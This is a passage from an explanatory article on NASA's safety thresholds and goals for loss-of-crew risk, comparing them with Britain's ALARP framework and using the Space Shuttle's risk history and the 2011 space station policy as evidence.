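# NASA's safety thresholds and safety goals: two risk limits and the duty to keep improving

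## Thresholds, goals and reasonable practicability

NASA's safety thresholds and safety goals are limits on the probability that a space mission will kill or permanently disable a member of its crew. The safety threshold is the highest risk NASA will tolerate from a spacecraft entering service. The safety goal is a lower risk that the spacecraft must reach as flights expose its faults and engineers correct them. NASA adopted the scheme around 2011, as it began to rely on private companies to carry its astronauts to low Earth orbit. NASA also requires every system to be as safe as reasonably practicable, but sets no number for this requirement. A system meets it when any further gain in safety would require a disproportionate sacrifice of money, time or performance.

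Loss of crew is NASA's term for the death or permanent disability of one or more crew members during a mission, and engineers write its probability as P(LOC). A P(LOC) of 1 in 500 means that about one in every 500 missions would end that way over a very long run of identical missions. NASA does not expect to reduce the figure to zero, so it must decide how safe is safe enough. In *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) explain why it uses two numbers to do this. The first version of a crewed spacecraft usually carries more risk than anyone would accept for the long term, and programmes that learn from their flights can reduce that risk considerably. A single strict limit would therefore prevent many new vehicles from flying, while a single lenient one would let the early risk become permanent.

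Nobody can measure P(LOC) directly, because crewed spacecraft fly too seldom. Engineers estimate it by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the accident scenarios they can identify, each a chain of events that might begin with a stuck valve and end with the death of the crew. They estimate the probability of each scenario and add up the results:

P(LOC) ≈ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The sum is a good approximation as long as the total is small. Suppose analysts find three accidents that could kill the crew of an imaginary capsule: an engine explosion at 1 in 1,000 per mission, a parachute failure at 1 in 2,000 and a heat-shield failure at 1 in 2,000. Adding these gives an estimated P(LOC) of 1 in 500. Analysts can take a probability straight from flight records if there are plenty of them, but otherwise they model how the accident would start and spread. For minor scenarios, they may settle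 for an upper bound. Every input is uncertain, so the calculation yields a range of possible values with different probabilities. For flights to the space station, NASA chose to compare the mean of this distribution with its limits.

The total can only include scenarios that somebody thought of. But Dezfuli and colleagues say NASA's limits apply to the actual risk, including whatever the analysts missed or underestimated. The Space Shuttle's record shows how large this unaccounted-for risk can be.

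### The British model

NASA acknowledges that its practicability requirement is related to two other principles, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), from the American nuclear industry, and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), from British health and safety law. ALARP is more useful for understanding NASA's scheme, because Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), combines it with two numerical boundaries on risk. HSE devised this combination for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to workplace hazards in general.

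The standard account is HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which divides risks into three regions. In the top region, the unacceptable, HSE would rule an activity out whatever its benefits, unless its operators can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the middle region, the tolerable, people put up with risks for the sake of jobs, electricity or cheaper goods, on the understanding that someone has assessed the risks properly, reviews them periodically and keeps them as low as reasonably practicable. HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk in this way from finding it acceptable. In the bottom region, the broadly acceptable, risks are comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life.

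HSE puts the upper boundary for an individual's risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The lower boundary is 1 in a million a year for both. Separately, HSE proposes to treat an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. These are guidelines, and HSE warns against using them as rigid benchmarks.

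HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the annual death rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,438 in construction, so even these dangerous trades were below a tenth of the ceiling for workers. Most of the pressure on employers must therefore come from other sources, much of it from the ALARP duty.

HSE's reasons for wanting both a ceiling and a duty to keep improving also apply to NASA. A rule that only compares costs with benefits sets no limit on the risk that one unlucky person may have to bear. A ceiling sets that limit, on the principle that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. But a ceiling alone gives an employer who is already below it no reason to fit a cheap guard to a dangerous machine.

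The legal meaning of the duty comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". An employer may decline a safety measure only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects a measure if its cost C exceeds its benefit B, but under ALARP the employer must adopt it unless C is greater than d × B, where d is some number above 1. HSE has no simple formula for ALARP, though it allows the disproportion to be larger when the initial risk is larger. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. In the great majority of real cases,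 inspectors compare the employer's precautions with established good practice instead of calculating costs and benefits.

An employer cannot justify leaving out a safety measure by saying it could not afford it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates British nuclear sites, does not consider whether a company can afford a measure when it judges whether the measure is reasonably practicable.

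Lawyers and ministers are now arguing over the gross-disproportion test. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, notes that a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court described the test as an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Nail's law firm had pressed for a plain test of proportionality, and in November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended one. In its reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government made the narrower promise to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. The three regions seem secure, because the government is not reviewing them and HSE does not intend to change their principles.

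### Adequate safety at NASA

NASA set out its own combination of limit and duty in the two volumes of its System Safety Handbook. Volume 1 (NASA, 2011) presents the general framework, and Volume 2 (NASA, 2014) adds definitions, methods and worked examples. Volume 2 is guidance and was meant to show how safety work at the agency should look perhaps ten years later, so it is poor evidence of what NASA's engineers were doing in 2014. NASA's *System Safety* page still lists both volumes among its current policy and guidance.

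Under the handbook's definition, a system is "adequately safe" if it meets the minimum tolerable level of safety and is as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP). Both principles apply from the first concept study to retirement.

The threshold and the goal belong to the first principle. NASA defines both as the "maximum tolerable probability of harm or loss from all sources of risk", and the difference between them is one of timing. The threshold is that maximum when the system first goes into operation. The goal is that maximum once the system has operated long enough for its users to "uncover and correct significant unknown and underappreciated risks", meaning the accident scenarios that analysts had missed or had judged too mildly. (A minimum level of safety and a maximum level of risk are the same thing here, since NASA measures safety performance as one minus the probability of harm.)

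Together the two numbers describe a limit that tightens as a system ages. The highest tolerable risk at time t, L(t), starts at the threshold and ends at the goal. A system whose risk lies between the two, in the improvement range, may fly. However, under NASA's human-rating rules, the agency's requirements for spacecraft that carry people, the programme must keep working actively to upgrade the system's safety until the system meets the goal or the programme ends. Dezfuli and colleagues point out that the rules specify no rate of improvement, so the path of L(t) from threshold to goal is not fixed.

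NASA weighs what society will tolerate against what engineers can build when it chooses such limits. The handbook recommends setting levels that can be achieved and verified with the available technology and money. A NASA threshold therefore partly reflects the state of rocketry, and the agency expects thresholds to become stricter as better vehicles change people's idea of what is possible.

Under the second principle, ASARP, engineers compare a design with the alternatives they have identified, not with an absolute number. The design qualifies if an incremental improvement in safety would bring an "intolerable or disproportionate" deterioration elsewhere. Dezfuli and colleagues represent the alternatives as points on a graph, with safety on one axis and cost, schedule and technical performance combined on the other. The designs along the outer edge of these points give the most safety for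 a given sacrifice. The ASARP designs are those on the part of the edge where safety is as high as it can go before cost, delay or lost performance becomes intolerable. Several designs may qualify, and this part of the edge has no exact limits, so deciding whether a design lies on it takes judgement.

A system can pass or fail each principle separately, so it can be in one of four states. The names in the table are NASA's, but the examples are invented. They concern a capsule whose highest tolerable risk is currently 1 in 200 per mission.

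| Within the limit? | ASARP? | NASA's name for the state | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Adequately safe | The risk is 1 in 400. The best remaining improvement would bring it to 1 in 410 and leave no room for cargo. |
| Yes | No | Sub-optimally safe as designed | The risk is 1 in 400. A better valve, cheap and ready to install, would bring it to 1 in 500, but nobody has installed it. |
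| No | Yes | Inherently unsafe system type | The risk is 1 in 100. The only improvements left would make the capsule too heavy to reach orbit. |
| No | No | Unsafe as designed | The risk is 1 in 100, and the better valve is still in its box. Installing it might bring the risk down to 1 in 250, or only to 1 in 150. |

A numerical limit alone would allow the capsule with the missing valve. Dezfuli and colleagues call it "ethically problematic" to accept a level of safety that could easily be improved. The two capsules at 1 in 100 therefore need different treatment. One needs its valve, and then engineers can check whether it meets the limit. The other has no practicable improvements left, and the problem is the kind of vehicle it is.

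Because the limit in the first column moves, a system can go from adequately safe to inherently unsafe without changing. Suppose the capsule has a goal of 1 in 1,000 and its risk is 1 in 400, with no practicable improvement outstanding. It is adequately safe on its first flight. If its risk is still 1 in 400 when it counts as mature, and there is still no practicable improvement to make, it is then an inherently unsafe type of system.

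### Where the practicability duty applies

NASA's scheme can be misread as a version of the British one, with the threshold as the upper boundary, the goal as the lower boundary and the practicability duty applying only between them. On that reading, a system above the threshold would be unacceptable, a system in the middle would have to be ASARP, and a system that had reached the goal would need no further improvement. British summaries encourage this misreading. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns sites with major accident hazards, describes risks in the middle region as tolerable only when they are ALARP.

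NASA treats being as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP) as "a separate and distinct consideration" from meeting a minimum level of safety. The duty reflects a wish to improve safety whatever its current level. Dezfuli and colleagues say that the search for risks, and where appropriate their reduction, should continue for the life of a programme whether or not it has met its goal. The duty also covers harms for which NASA sets no limit. For the loss of a replaceable piece of equipment, ASARP alone may be enough. The improvement range differs in having a compulsory upgrade programme. That programme may stop once a vehicle meets its goal, but if someone then finds a cheap and effective fix, the duty to make it remains.

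The reading also understates the goal. NASA defines the goal as the most risk it will tolerate from a mature system, although it also calls it a target, which could be mistaken for an aspiration. In practice, however, without a date for maturity or a rate of progress, it is hard to say when a vehicle stuck in the improvement range has broken a limit. A programme could keep upgrading for decades, never reach the goal and still comply with the letter of the rules.

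In Britain, HSE notes that employers must reduce risks wherever it is reasonably practicable, even in the broadly acceptable region. The lower boundary mainly affects how much attention the regulator pays, since HSE would not usually press for further reductions below it unless reasonably practicable measures were available.

The two schemes differ most in how they use their numbers. HSE's two boundaries apply at the same time and separate risks it forbids, risks it tolerates on conditions and risks it regards as trivial. Both of NASA's numbers are upper limits, the threshold for a young system and the goal for a mature one. In British terms, the goal is a later and stricter version of the upper boundary. NASA has no equivalent of the lower boundary, so it treats no level of risk to a crew as trivial.

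HSE also measures an individual's risk of death per year, while NASA measures the risk per mission that at least one crew member will die or suffer permanent disability. An astronaut who flew once a year in the imaginary capsule, at its limit of 1 in 200, could face up to five times the risk at HSE's ceiling for workers. HSE did accept that "fairly exceptional groups" might exceed that ceiling, and astronauts are presumably such a group.

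NASA's duty is in some ways less strict than the British one. Its engineers need only show disproportion, not the gross disproportion that British employers must show. NASA also counts lost technical performance, such as payload, as a sacrifice, along with money and time. It describes an ASARP system as one that puts safety first within the constraints of cost and schedule, so what is practicable depends partly on a programme's budget, whereas ONR refuses to consider what a company can afford. But NASA is stricter about continuing improvement, which it makes compulsory until a vehicle reaches its goal. HSE's list of "fallacies" about ALARP includes the idea that it means raising standards continually, and HSE accepts that bringing old equipment up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable.

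Critics object that such duties have no natural stopping point. The UK government complains that nuclear regulators, guided by an over-cautious reading of the tolerability framework, work towards a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. It says this has led to expensive upgrades with no benefit to health. The government promised that a panel of experts would define the framework's terms for the nuclear industry by June 2026, but *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. American regulators have gone further, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposing to drop ALARA after 50 years, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares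 to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026). Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Brumfiel that ALARA had been a fair idea but had in practice forced companies into ever more stringent protection.

The objection has less force for astronauts. It concerns doses so small that reducing them further may help nobody, while a crew facing odds of one in hundreds or low thousands is at much greater risk. Caffrey's other complaint, that the word "reasonable" is ambiguous, applies fully to NASA, which has had to develop methods for judging what is practicable in a particular design.

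### Acquirers, providers and the safety case

NASA separates the role of setting safety limits from the role of showing that a spacecraft meets them. The acquirer is the NASA organisation that orders a system or service, sets its safety requirements and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The provider, which may be a contractor or another part of NASA, designs and builds the system and sometimes operates it. A provider that hires a subcontractor also becomes an acquirer, with all the duties of one. When an acquirer takes delivery, it accepts the provider's estimate of the risk and the chance that the true risk is higher.

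The provider presents a risk-informed safety case, a document arguing that the system is adequately safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It consists of claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. For the imaginary capsule, one claim might be that the parachutes will fail no more than once in 2,000 missions. The evidence might be a series of drop tests, and the reasoning would have to show that the tests reproduced the speeds and temperatures of a real return from orbit. Other claims would cover the practicability duty, with evidence about the alternatives the engineers considered and why they rejected them.

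People who argue that their own system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports that conclusion. NASA therefore has the provider first search for ways the system could fail, and then argue that it is safe nonetheless. An independent team acting for the acquirer then looks for flaws in the argument. The provider revises the safety case at each major milestone and whenever circumstances change, for instance after a budget cut. NASA expected the whole framework, including the safety case, to add about one per cent to the lifetime cost of a system.

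Safety cases are standard in the UK nuclear industry, but the UK government now considers them excessively detailed and too often the work of consultants ticking boxes for regulators. NASA's writers similarly worried that a safety case could become a paper exercise in which engineers repeat what they already believe. Their main protection against this is the independent review, and its value depends on whether the reviewers have the time and standing to object.

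The case informs the acquirer's decision, but NASA leaves the acquirer free to accept or reject the risk of any system, whether or not anyone has followed the handbook. The provider can show only that the risk it has identified and calculated falls within the figure the acquirer gave it. The acquirer must justify that figure by showing that it is far enough below the threshold to leave room for the risk of accidents that nobody has foreseen.

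## The Space Shuttle: estimated risk against actual risk

NASA's best evidence of how much safety margin to leave comes from the Space Shuttle, which it flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. The crews died on two of those flights. The Shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter for the astronauts, a fuel tank covered in insulating foam, and two solid rocket boosters. In January 1986, a rubber seal in one of Challenger's boosters failed, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch. In 2003, a piece of foam from the tank punctured the leading edge of Columbia's wing during the climb to orbit, and hot gas entered the hole during reentry.

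NASA designed the Shuttle decades before it had safety thresholds and goals. But analysts estimated the vehicle's risk repeatedly, and by the end of the programme they could compare the earlier estimates with a much fuller understanding of the risk. NASA based its argument for two limits on that comparison, which also supported the safety margin, the part of the permitted risk that an acquirer reserves for scenarios that analysts have missed or underestimated.

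### Five predictions

NASA lists five main predictions of the Shuttle's P(LOC) in Volume 2 of its handbook.

| Date | Estimated P(LOC) | Method | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement | The failure record of earlier solid rockets |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | The same approach, with more use of failure data | A detailed model of the Shuttle's own accident scenarios |
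| 1995 | 1 in 131 | PRA of limited scope | Most of the orbiter's systems and some external hazards |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | A similar PRA, never published | Interactions between the main parts of the vehicle |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full-scope PRA | Spacewalks, payloads and ground operations |

NASA already distrusted risk calculations when it produced the 1982 figure. During the Apollo programme, analysts had put the chance of a successful Moon mission below 5 per cent. According to Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, NASA's Administrator feared that such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, put much of the blame on the Apollo analysts for using pessimistic subsystem failure rates instead of averages. Apollo's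 success then discredited both the estimates and the method.

NASA still had to estimate the Shuttle's risk, because it planned to launch spacecraft carrying plutonium. A panel from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon assessed the odds of a nuclear accident on such missions, and the White House used the panel's figures to decide whether to launch. Jones says the first study identified the solid boosters as the greatest danger. Rockets of that kind had failed in about 1 launch in 40, but NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Jones does not name the study, but the figures match those of 1982. An Air Force review criticized the "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction".

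In their defence, NASA officials argued that the older failures involved unmanned rockets, and that for a vehicle with people on board "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". The physicist Richard Feynman quoted this in his appendix to the Presidential Commission's *Report on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) and could not tell whether it meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also found that NASA's managers put the risk of a fatal failure at 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* reported that even after the accident, officials at a hearing described the dispute over the boosters as one of mathematical judgement and not of actual safety.

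The 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 was far closer to the actual risk than the more elaborate estimates of the 1990s. One likely reason is that a failure record includes accidents nobody predicted, which a list of scenarios would miss. However, a failure record gives engineers little help in finding what to fix on a new vehicle.

Analysts began using PRA seriously after Challenger. *Probabilistic risk assessment of the Space Shuttle* (Fragola, Maggio and colleagues, 1995) covered only the loss of the vehicle in nominal operation. Because resources were short, its analysts left out a number of components, assuming they added negligible risk. They also ignored the chance that a micrometeoroid, a speck of natural debris in space, might pierce anything other than the heat-shield tiles. Paté-Cornell and Dillon give the study's range for the risk as 1 in 76 to 1 in 230.

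Analysts made the 1998 estimate with a new NASA program called QRAS. Paté-Cornell and Dillon write that its first version treated accident sequences as independent, even when they shared a cause. It also didn't properly account for external events. Separate teams in Houston and Alabama modelled different parts of the Shuttle, and they generally included only components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, either alone or after the loss of one backup. Earlier studies had found that less critical components could contribute up to 30 per cent of the risk.

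The full-scope model that NASA developed after Columbia was a much bigger undertaking, with almost 200 contributors. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, report a mean risk of 1 in 85 per mission, with a 90 per cent uncertainty range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. They note that this agrees well with the flight record, which then stood at two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This agreement supports the model less than it appears to, because the modellers knew about both accidents when they built it, and because 1 in 65 is an average over three decades in which the risk changed enormously.

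### The risk in hindsight

In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), Teri Hamlin, an analyst at NASA's Johnson Space Center, used the full model to find out how much the Shuttle's risk had changed. Hamlin picked out the flights at which something important about the vehicle or its operation had changed, then adjusted the model to match the Shuttle as it was at each one. For the early flights, for example, the model included the original booster joints and left out inspection and repair of the heat shield in orbit, which crews could do only after the Columbia accident. Hamlin then recalculated the probability of losing the crew and vehicle, using what engineers had learned in 30 years.

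The estimated risk for the first flight was 1 in 12. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper account of the study that gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. The estimate for the first flight may be slightly lower because that flight had ejection seats, which NASA later removed. On either account, the early risk was about 1 in 10, and by the end of the programme it was 1 in 90.

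NASA's handbook gives the size of the main changes in risk. The figures in the last column below are approximate because they come from applying those changes one after another to a starting risk of 1 in 10.

| Event | Effect on risk | P(LOC) afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign after Challenger | Down about 40% | 1 in 17 |
| New protection on the booster nose caps, to reduce debris strikes | Down about 53% | 1 in 35 |
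| New process for applying foam to the tank | Up about 80% | 1 in 20 |
| Vent holes in the foam | Down by a factor of about 2.2 | 1 in 43 |
| Changes after Columbia | Down about 35% | 1 in 67 |

Smaller improvements and rounding account for the remaining distance to 1 in 90.

The increase in the third row was an unintended result of regulation. NASA had to stop using a Freon gas to spray foam on the tank, and the new foam shed more debris, which struck the orbiter. The change came in the late 1990s, so the lowest PRA risk estimate in the Shuttle's history, 1 in 234, dates from about the time the risk had nearly doubled. Hamlin found that risk could also rise when managers accepted less safety in return for more performance.

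Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps. It barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody was dealing with the faults that contributed most to it, and the largest reductions came after the accidents had exposed those faults. Engineers often expect a new system to become more reliable with each flight, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Hamlin's figure for the Shuttle's risk falls only when somebody changes the vehicle or the way NASA operates it, not when engineers only learn more about it. The day after the Challenger accident, engineers knew much more about the booster seals than they had the day before, but an identical Shuttle would have been just as dangerous to fly. In *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy*, a presentation from NASA's safety office, Groen (2011) likewise attributes the Shuttle's progress to design changes and not to improved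 knowledge.

The handbook calls Hamlin's figures the actual risk, but they are also estimates. The flight record is consistent with them but cannot confirm them. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, NASA would lose an average of 2.5 vehicles in 25 flights, and it lost one. The chance of losing no more than one at that risk is about 27 per cent, so the crews may have been somewhat lucky, or the true risk may have been somewhat lower than 1 in 10.

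### Known and underappreciated risk

Some of the gap between the predictions and the hindsight figures was avoidable, since it was known before any Shuttle accident that solid rockets sometimes explode. To set a safety margin, NASA wanted to know how large the gap would have been if competent analysts had done a full PRA with all the knowledge available at the time.

Dezfuli and colleagues call a risk known if analysts have identified the scenario behind it and assessed it correctly. They distinguish unknown risks, which nobody has identified, from underappreciated risks, which analysts underestimate because they do not properly understand how the accident would happen. A hazard that analysts never studied does not count as underappreciated.

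Dezfuli and colleagues attribute both Shuttle accidents to underappreciated risks. Engineers had known for years before the Challenger accident that hot gas was damaging the booster seals, but NASA had postponed a redesign. The tank's foam insulation had also attracted attention before it destroyed Columbia. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe a study of the orbiter's tiles from the early 1990s, when only two tiles had failed in flight. Debris, probably insulation from the tank, had knocked one of them off. Different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles, and in 2001 Paté-Cornell and Dillon cited falling insulation as an example of a danger that analysts would catch only by studying the whole vehicle. Two years later, foam hit a carbon panel on Columbia's wing, rather than a tile, and destroyed the orbiter.

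To estimate the known risk before each flight, the handbook draws on *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). Benjamin started from Hamlin's list of the most probable fatal scenarios and considered what it would have looked like if neither accident had happened. For debris strikes during ascent and the catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor, he replaced the high early probabilities with the much lower ones from the modern model. This assumes that analysts who had not seen the accidents would have thought the original foam and boosters about as safe as the improved ones later became.

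For the first flight, this lowers the total from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. Just two scenarios therefore accounted for about 70 per cent of the risk. Repeating the process for later flights gives a second curve below Hamlin's, and the ratio between the two shows how much a good PRA would have missed:

actual risk ÷ known risk ≈ 5 before flight 25 (Challenger's last)

actual risk ÷ known risk ≈ 3 before flight 87

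By flight 87, engineers had fixed the booster seals, but they still underestimated the risk from the foam. When NASA calculates this ratio before a system's first flight, it calls the result the safety performance factor.

The factor of 5 depends heavily on what the imaginary analysts would have believed. In the modern model, the chance of a motor failure is about 1 in 1,500 per flight. The Air Force review had concluded from past launches that a booster would fail about once in 100 launches, or about 1 in 50 for a Shuttle, which had two. If analysts had used that figure for the first flight, their total would have been about 1 in 23, and the actual risk would have been only twice the known risk. On this view, much of the "underappreciated" risk was visible in data that NASA chose not to use.

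In another respect, the method understates how much early analysts missed, because it assumes that they correctly understood every scenario from the start except the two behind the accidents. The handbook justifies this assumption on the basis that the Shuttle used fairly mature technology, so testing had removed most of the unknowns before the first flight. The Shuttle's software is a counterexample. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports that the main flight software still contained more than 300 undiscovered errors at the time of the Challenger accident. Most of these were harmless, but an earlier error, present on the first mission, could have frozen all four main computers if the engines had failed in a particular sequence. The crew of the second mission encountered it five months later in a simulator, where the backup system took over successfully.

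The factor, whatever its exact value, covers only what a thorough and honest analysis would miss. The 1982 estimate was 100 to 1,000 times too low. An acquirer who had multiplied that estimate by 5 would still have expected no more than one loss in 200 flights.

### From the record to the rule

The Shuttle's history supports NASA's case against a single limit. A limit of 1 in 90 from the start would have grounded the Shuttle for most of the program, and a permanent limit of 1 in 10 would have allowed NASA to keep losing an average of one crew every ten flights.

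The second curve is the reason for a safety margin. If a provider soundly calculates a risk of 1 in 50 for a vehicle like the early Shuttle, the acquirer should expect the true risk to be nearer 1 in 10. Groen expected the problem to be worst in new designs, where most of the risk comes from a lack of validation rather than from random failures.

NASA uses the term "safety growth" for the fall in risk as operators find and correct faults. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the Shuttle's results in which the total risk halves about every 40 flights, and they found a similar rate in the failure records of older rockets. They attribute it to the practice of removing each fault as soon as it appears. The smooth curve is useful for planning, but the actual risk fell in steps. The Shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last flight with almost no improvement, even though the seals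 had already shown damage. At the average rate, the risk would have fallen by about a third over that period. Safety growth therefore does not show that flying is enough by itself, and it is a good reason for NASA to insist on an active upgrade programme while a vehicle is in the improvement range. The foam episode shows that even a vehicle that has been getting safer needs a fresh assessment whenever someone changes a material or a process.

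One programme with two fatal accidents is limited evidence for numbers such as 5 and 3. Benjamin and colleagues looked for similar gaps elsewhere and found one in nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study, the first modern full-scale PRA of American reactors, predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, which is about four times the predicted rate. The comparison is loose because the study did not cover Soviet reactors, but it suggests that the problem also occurs outside spaceflight.

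Hindsight also makes the missed risks look more obvious than they were. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme at its end, said of the true risk that "there was no way to know at the time". That is fair about the exact figure but too generous about its rough size, given the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the 1983 estimate of 1 in 35. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite later work showing that a statistical analysis of the Shuttle's near misses before 1986 could have shown the risk to be much higher than NASA's official figures.

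Hamlin's model may still be incomplete. The ten most probable fatal scenarios in the 2009 version do not include a software error. Orr's analysis helped persuade NASA to add software to the model, and by the Shuttle's 133rd flight, in 2011, a fatal software error during ascent ranked sixth, at 1 in 4,400. This added little to the total risk of 1 in 90. But a serious weakness that never showed up in 135 flights would be missing from both curves, and even the hindsight figures would then be too low.

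## Flights to the space station: the 2011 policy

While Hamlin was recalculating the Shuttle's risk, NASA was deciding how safe the Shuttle's successors had to be. The Shuttle was about to retire, and NASA planned to pay private companies to fly its astronauts to the International Space Station. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created in 1968 to advise NASA's Administrator, had been asking for years how much risk the agency would accept.

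### Why NASA needed a number

Groen's presentation reproduces two of the panel's recommendations. The first, from 2006, was about the Shuttle. At a meeting at the Kennedy Space Center, the panel found that engineers were assessing launch risks with various unrelated tools, and that they sometimes advised managers on single hazards without considering the launch's overall risk. Before one recent flight, discussion had focused heavily on two of the 569 potentially catastrophic hazards then known, and nobody had assessed the overall likelihood of a catastrophe. The panel also found little guidance on which risks NASA was prepared to accept.

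Suppose each of the 569 hazards had a probability of 1 in 50,000 per flight. A manager could reasonably dismiss any one of them, but their combined probability would be about 1 in 88, roughly the Shuttle's entire risk per flight by the end of the program.

NASA's human-rating rules still relied mainly on redundancy and did not yet depend on any such total. Redundancy means fitting backups so that the crew survives if a part fails. A fixed requirement for backups is easy to check, but the protection it gives varies widely. If two identical valves each fail independently once in 1,000 missions, both will fail about once in a million missions. If cold weather also freezes both once in 5,000 missions, the pair will fail about 200 times as often. Backups also add weight and complexity, which can make the rest of the vehicle more dangerous.

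In 2008 NASA issued a new version of the rules, NASA Procedural Requirements (NPR) 8705.2B. Engineers now had to use safety and engineering analyses to determine how many failures a system should be able to survive, and how.

In its second recommendation, from 2009, the panel welcomed the change because developers would have to look for risks early and could find designs that were more efficient, safer or both. But it warned that the approach was "viable only if a common understanding of 'sufficiently safe' exists". A rule that requires backups contains a rough standard of safety, even if nobody has calculated it. NASA had relaxed that standard and left each programme to decide what was safe enough. The panel expected developers to decide differently, and it worried most about spacecraft that private firms or other countries might build and NASA might later use.

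It therefore asked NASA to state acceptable risk levels, with confidence intervals, for each category of activity, and to share them with any organisation that might carry its astronauts. As a starting point, it suggested the limits that Constellation, NASA's programme for returning to the Moon, had set for its own missions.

### Three levels for a 210-day mission

NASA reviewed its tolerance for risk in 2010. The results appear in the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2010* (2011), which gives three levels of risk for a 210-day mission to the station: the threshold, the goal, and a level between them for the vehicle's designers, which is stricter than the threshold.

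| Level | Highest P(LOC) per mission | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety threshold | 1 in 150 | NASA's leaders, when they decide whether to acquire a system. They would normally cancel a programme that exceeded it. |
| "Build to" level | 1 in 270 | The programme and its designers |
| Safety goal | 1 in 750 | The programme, as the long-term aim of its upgrades |

A 2011 decision memorandum to the Administrator addressed NASA's safety goals and thresholds for flights to the space station. NASA later used the 1-in-270 level in its requirements for commercial crew vehicles.

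Keeping a crew on the station continuously for ten years takes about 17 missions of 210 days. If each mission had a 1 in 150 risk of losing its crew, the chance of losing at least one crew in that time would be about 11 per cent. At 1 in 750, it would be about 2 per cent.

The panel's report does not divide the threshold or the goal between launch, the stay in orbit and the return. Spaceflight Now reported in December 2010 that NASA's new standards for commercial crews included limits of 1 in 1,000 for launch and 1 in 1,000 for re-entry. These add up to 1 in 500, so a vehicle that only just met them and the build-to level could have a risk of about 1 in 590 for the months in orbit. To reach the goal of 1 in 750, engineers would have to make launch and re-entry safer than these limits, because the combined risk of 1 in 500 already exceeds the goal.

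The gap between the threshold of 1 in 150 and the build-to level of 1 in 270 is a buffer for accidents that the analysts missed. If a vehicle's calculated risk is 1 in 270, missed accidents can add about 1 in 340 before the total reaches the threshold, at which point the true risk would be 1.8 times the calculated risk. This buffer is small compared with the error for the Shuttle, whose actual risk before the Challenger accident was about five times the known risk. If a new vehicle had the same ratio and a calculated risk of 1 in 270, its true risk would be 1 in 54. It would be more dangerous than the Shuttle NASA was retiring, even though its calculated risk was within the limit.

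A capsule might well have a lower ratio than the Shuttle, because it is simpler and its crew can escape a failing rocket. But NASA chose its buffer before Benjamin and colleagues had worked out the Shuttle's ratio. Dezfuli and colleagues also acknowledge that the thresholds and goals do not explicitly address how to account for accidents that analysts miss.

### The mean and the missing deadline

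According to Dezfuli and colleagues, the 2011 memorandum required analysts to use PRA methods similar to those used in the Shuttle, space station and Constellation programmes, and to compare the mean P(LOC) with the limits. The panel had asked for confidence intervals, which would have required a different kind of test.

Suppose analysts think there is an 80 per cent chance that a capsule's risk is 1 in 500 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100, because they are unsure about one valve. The mean is:

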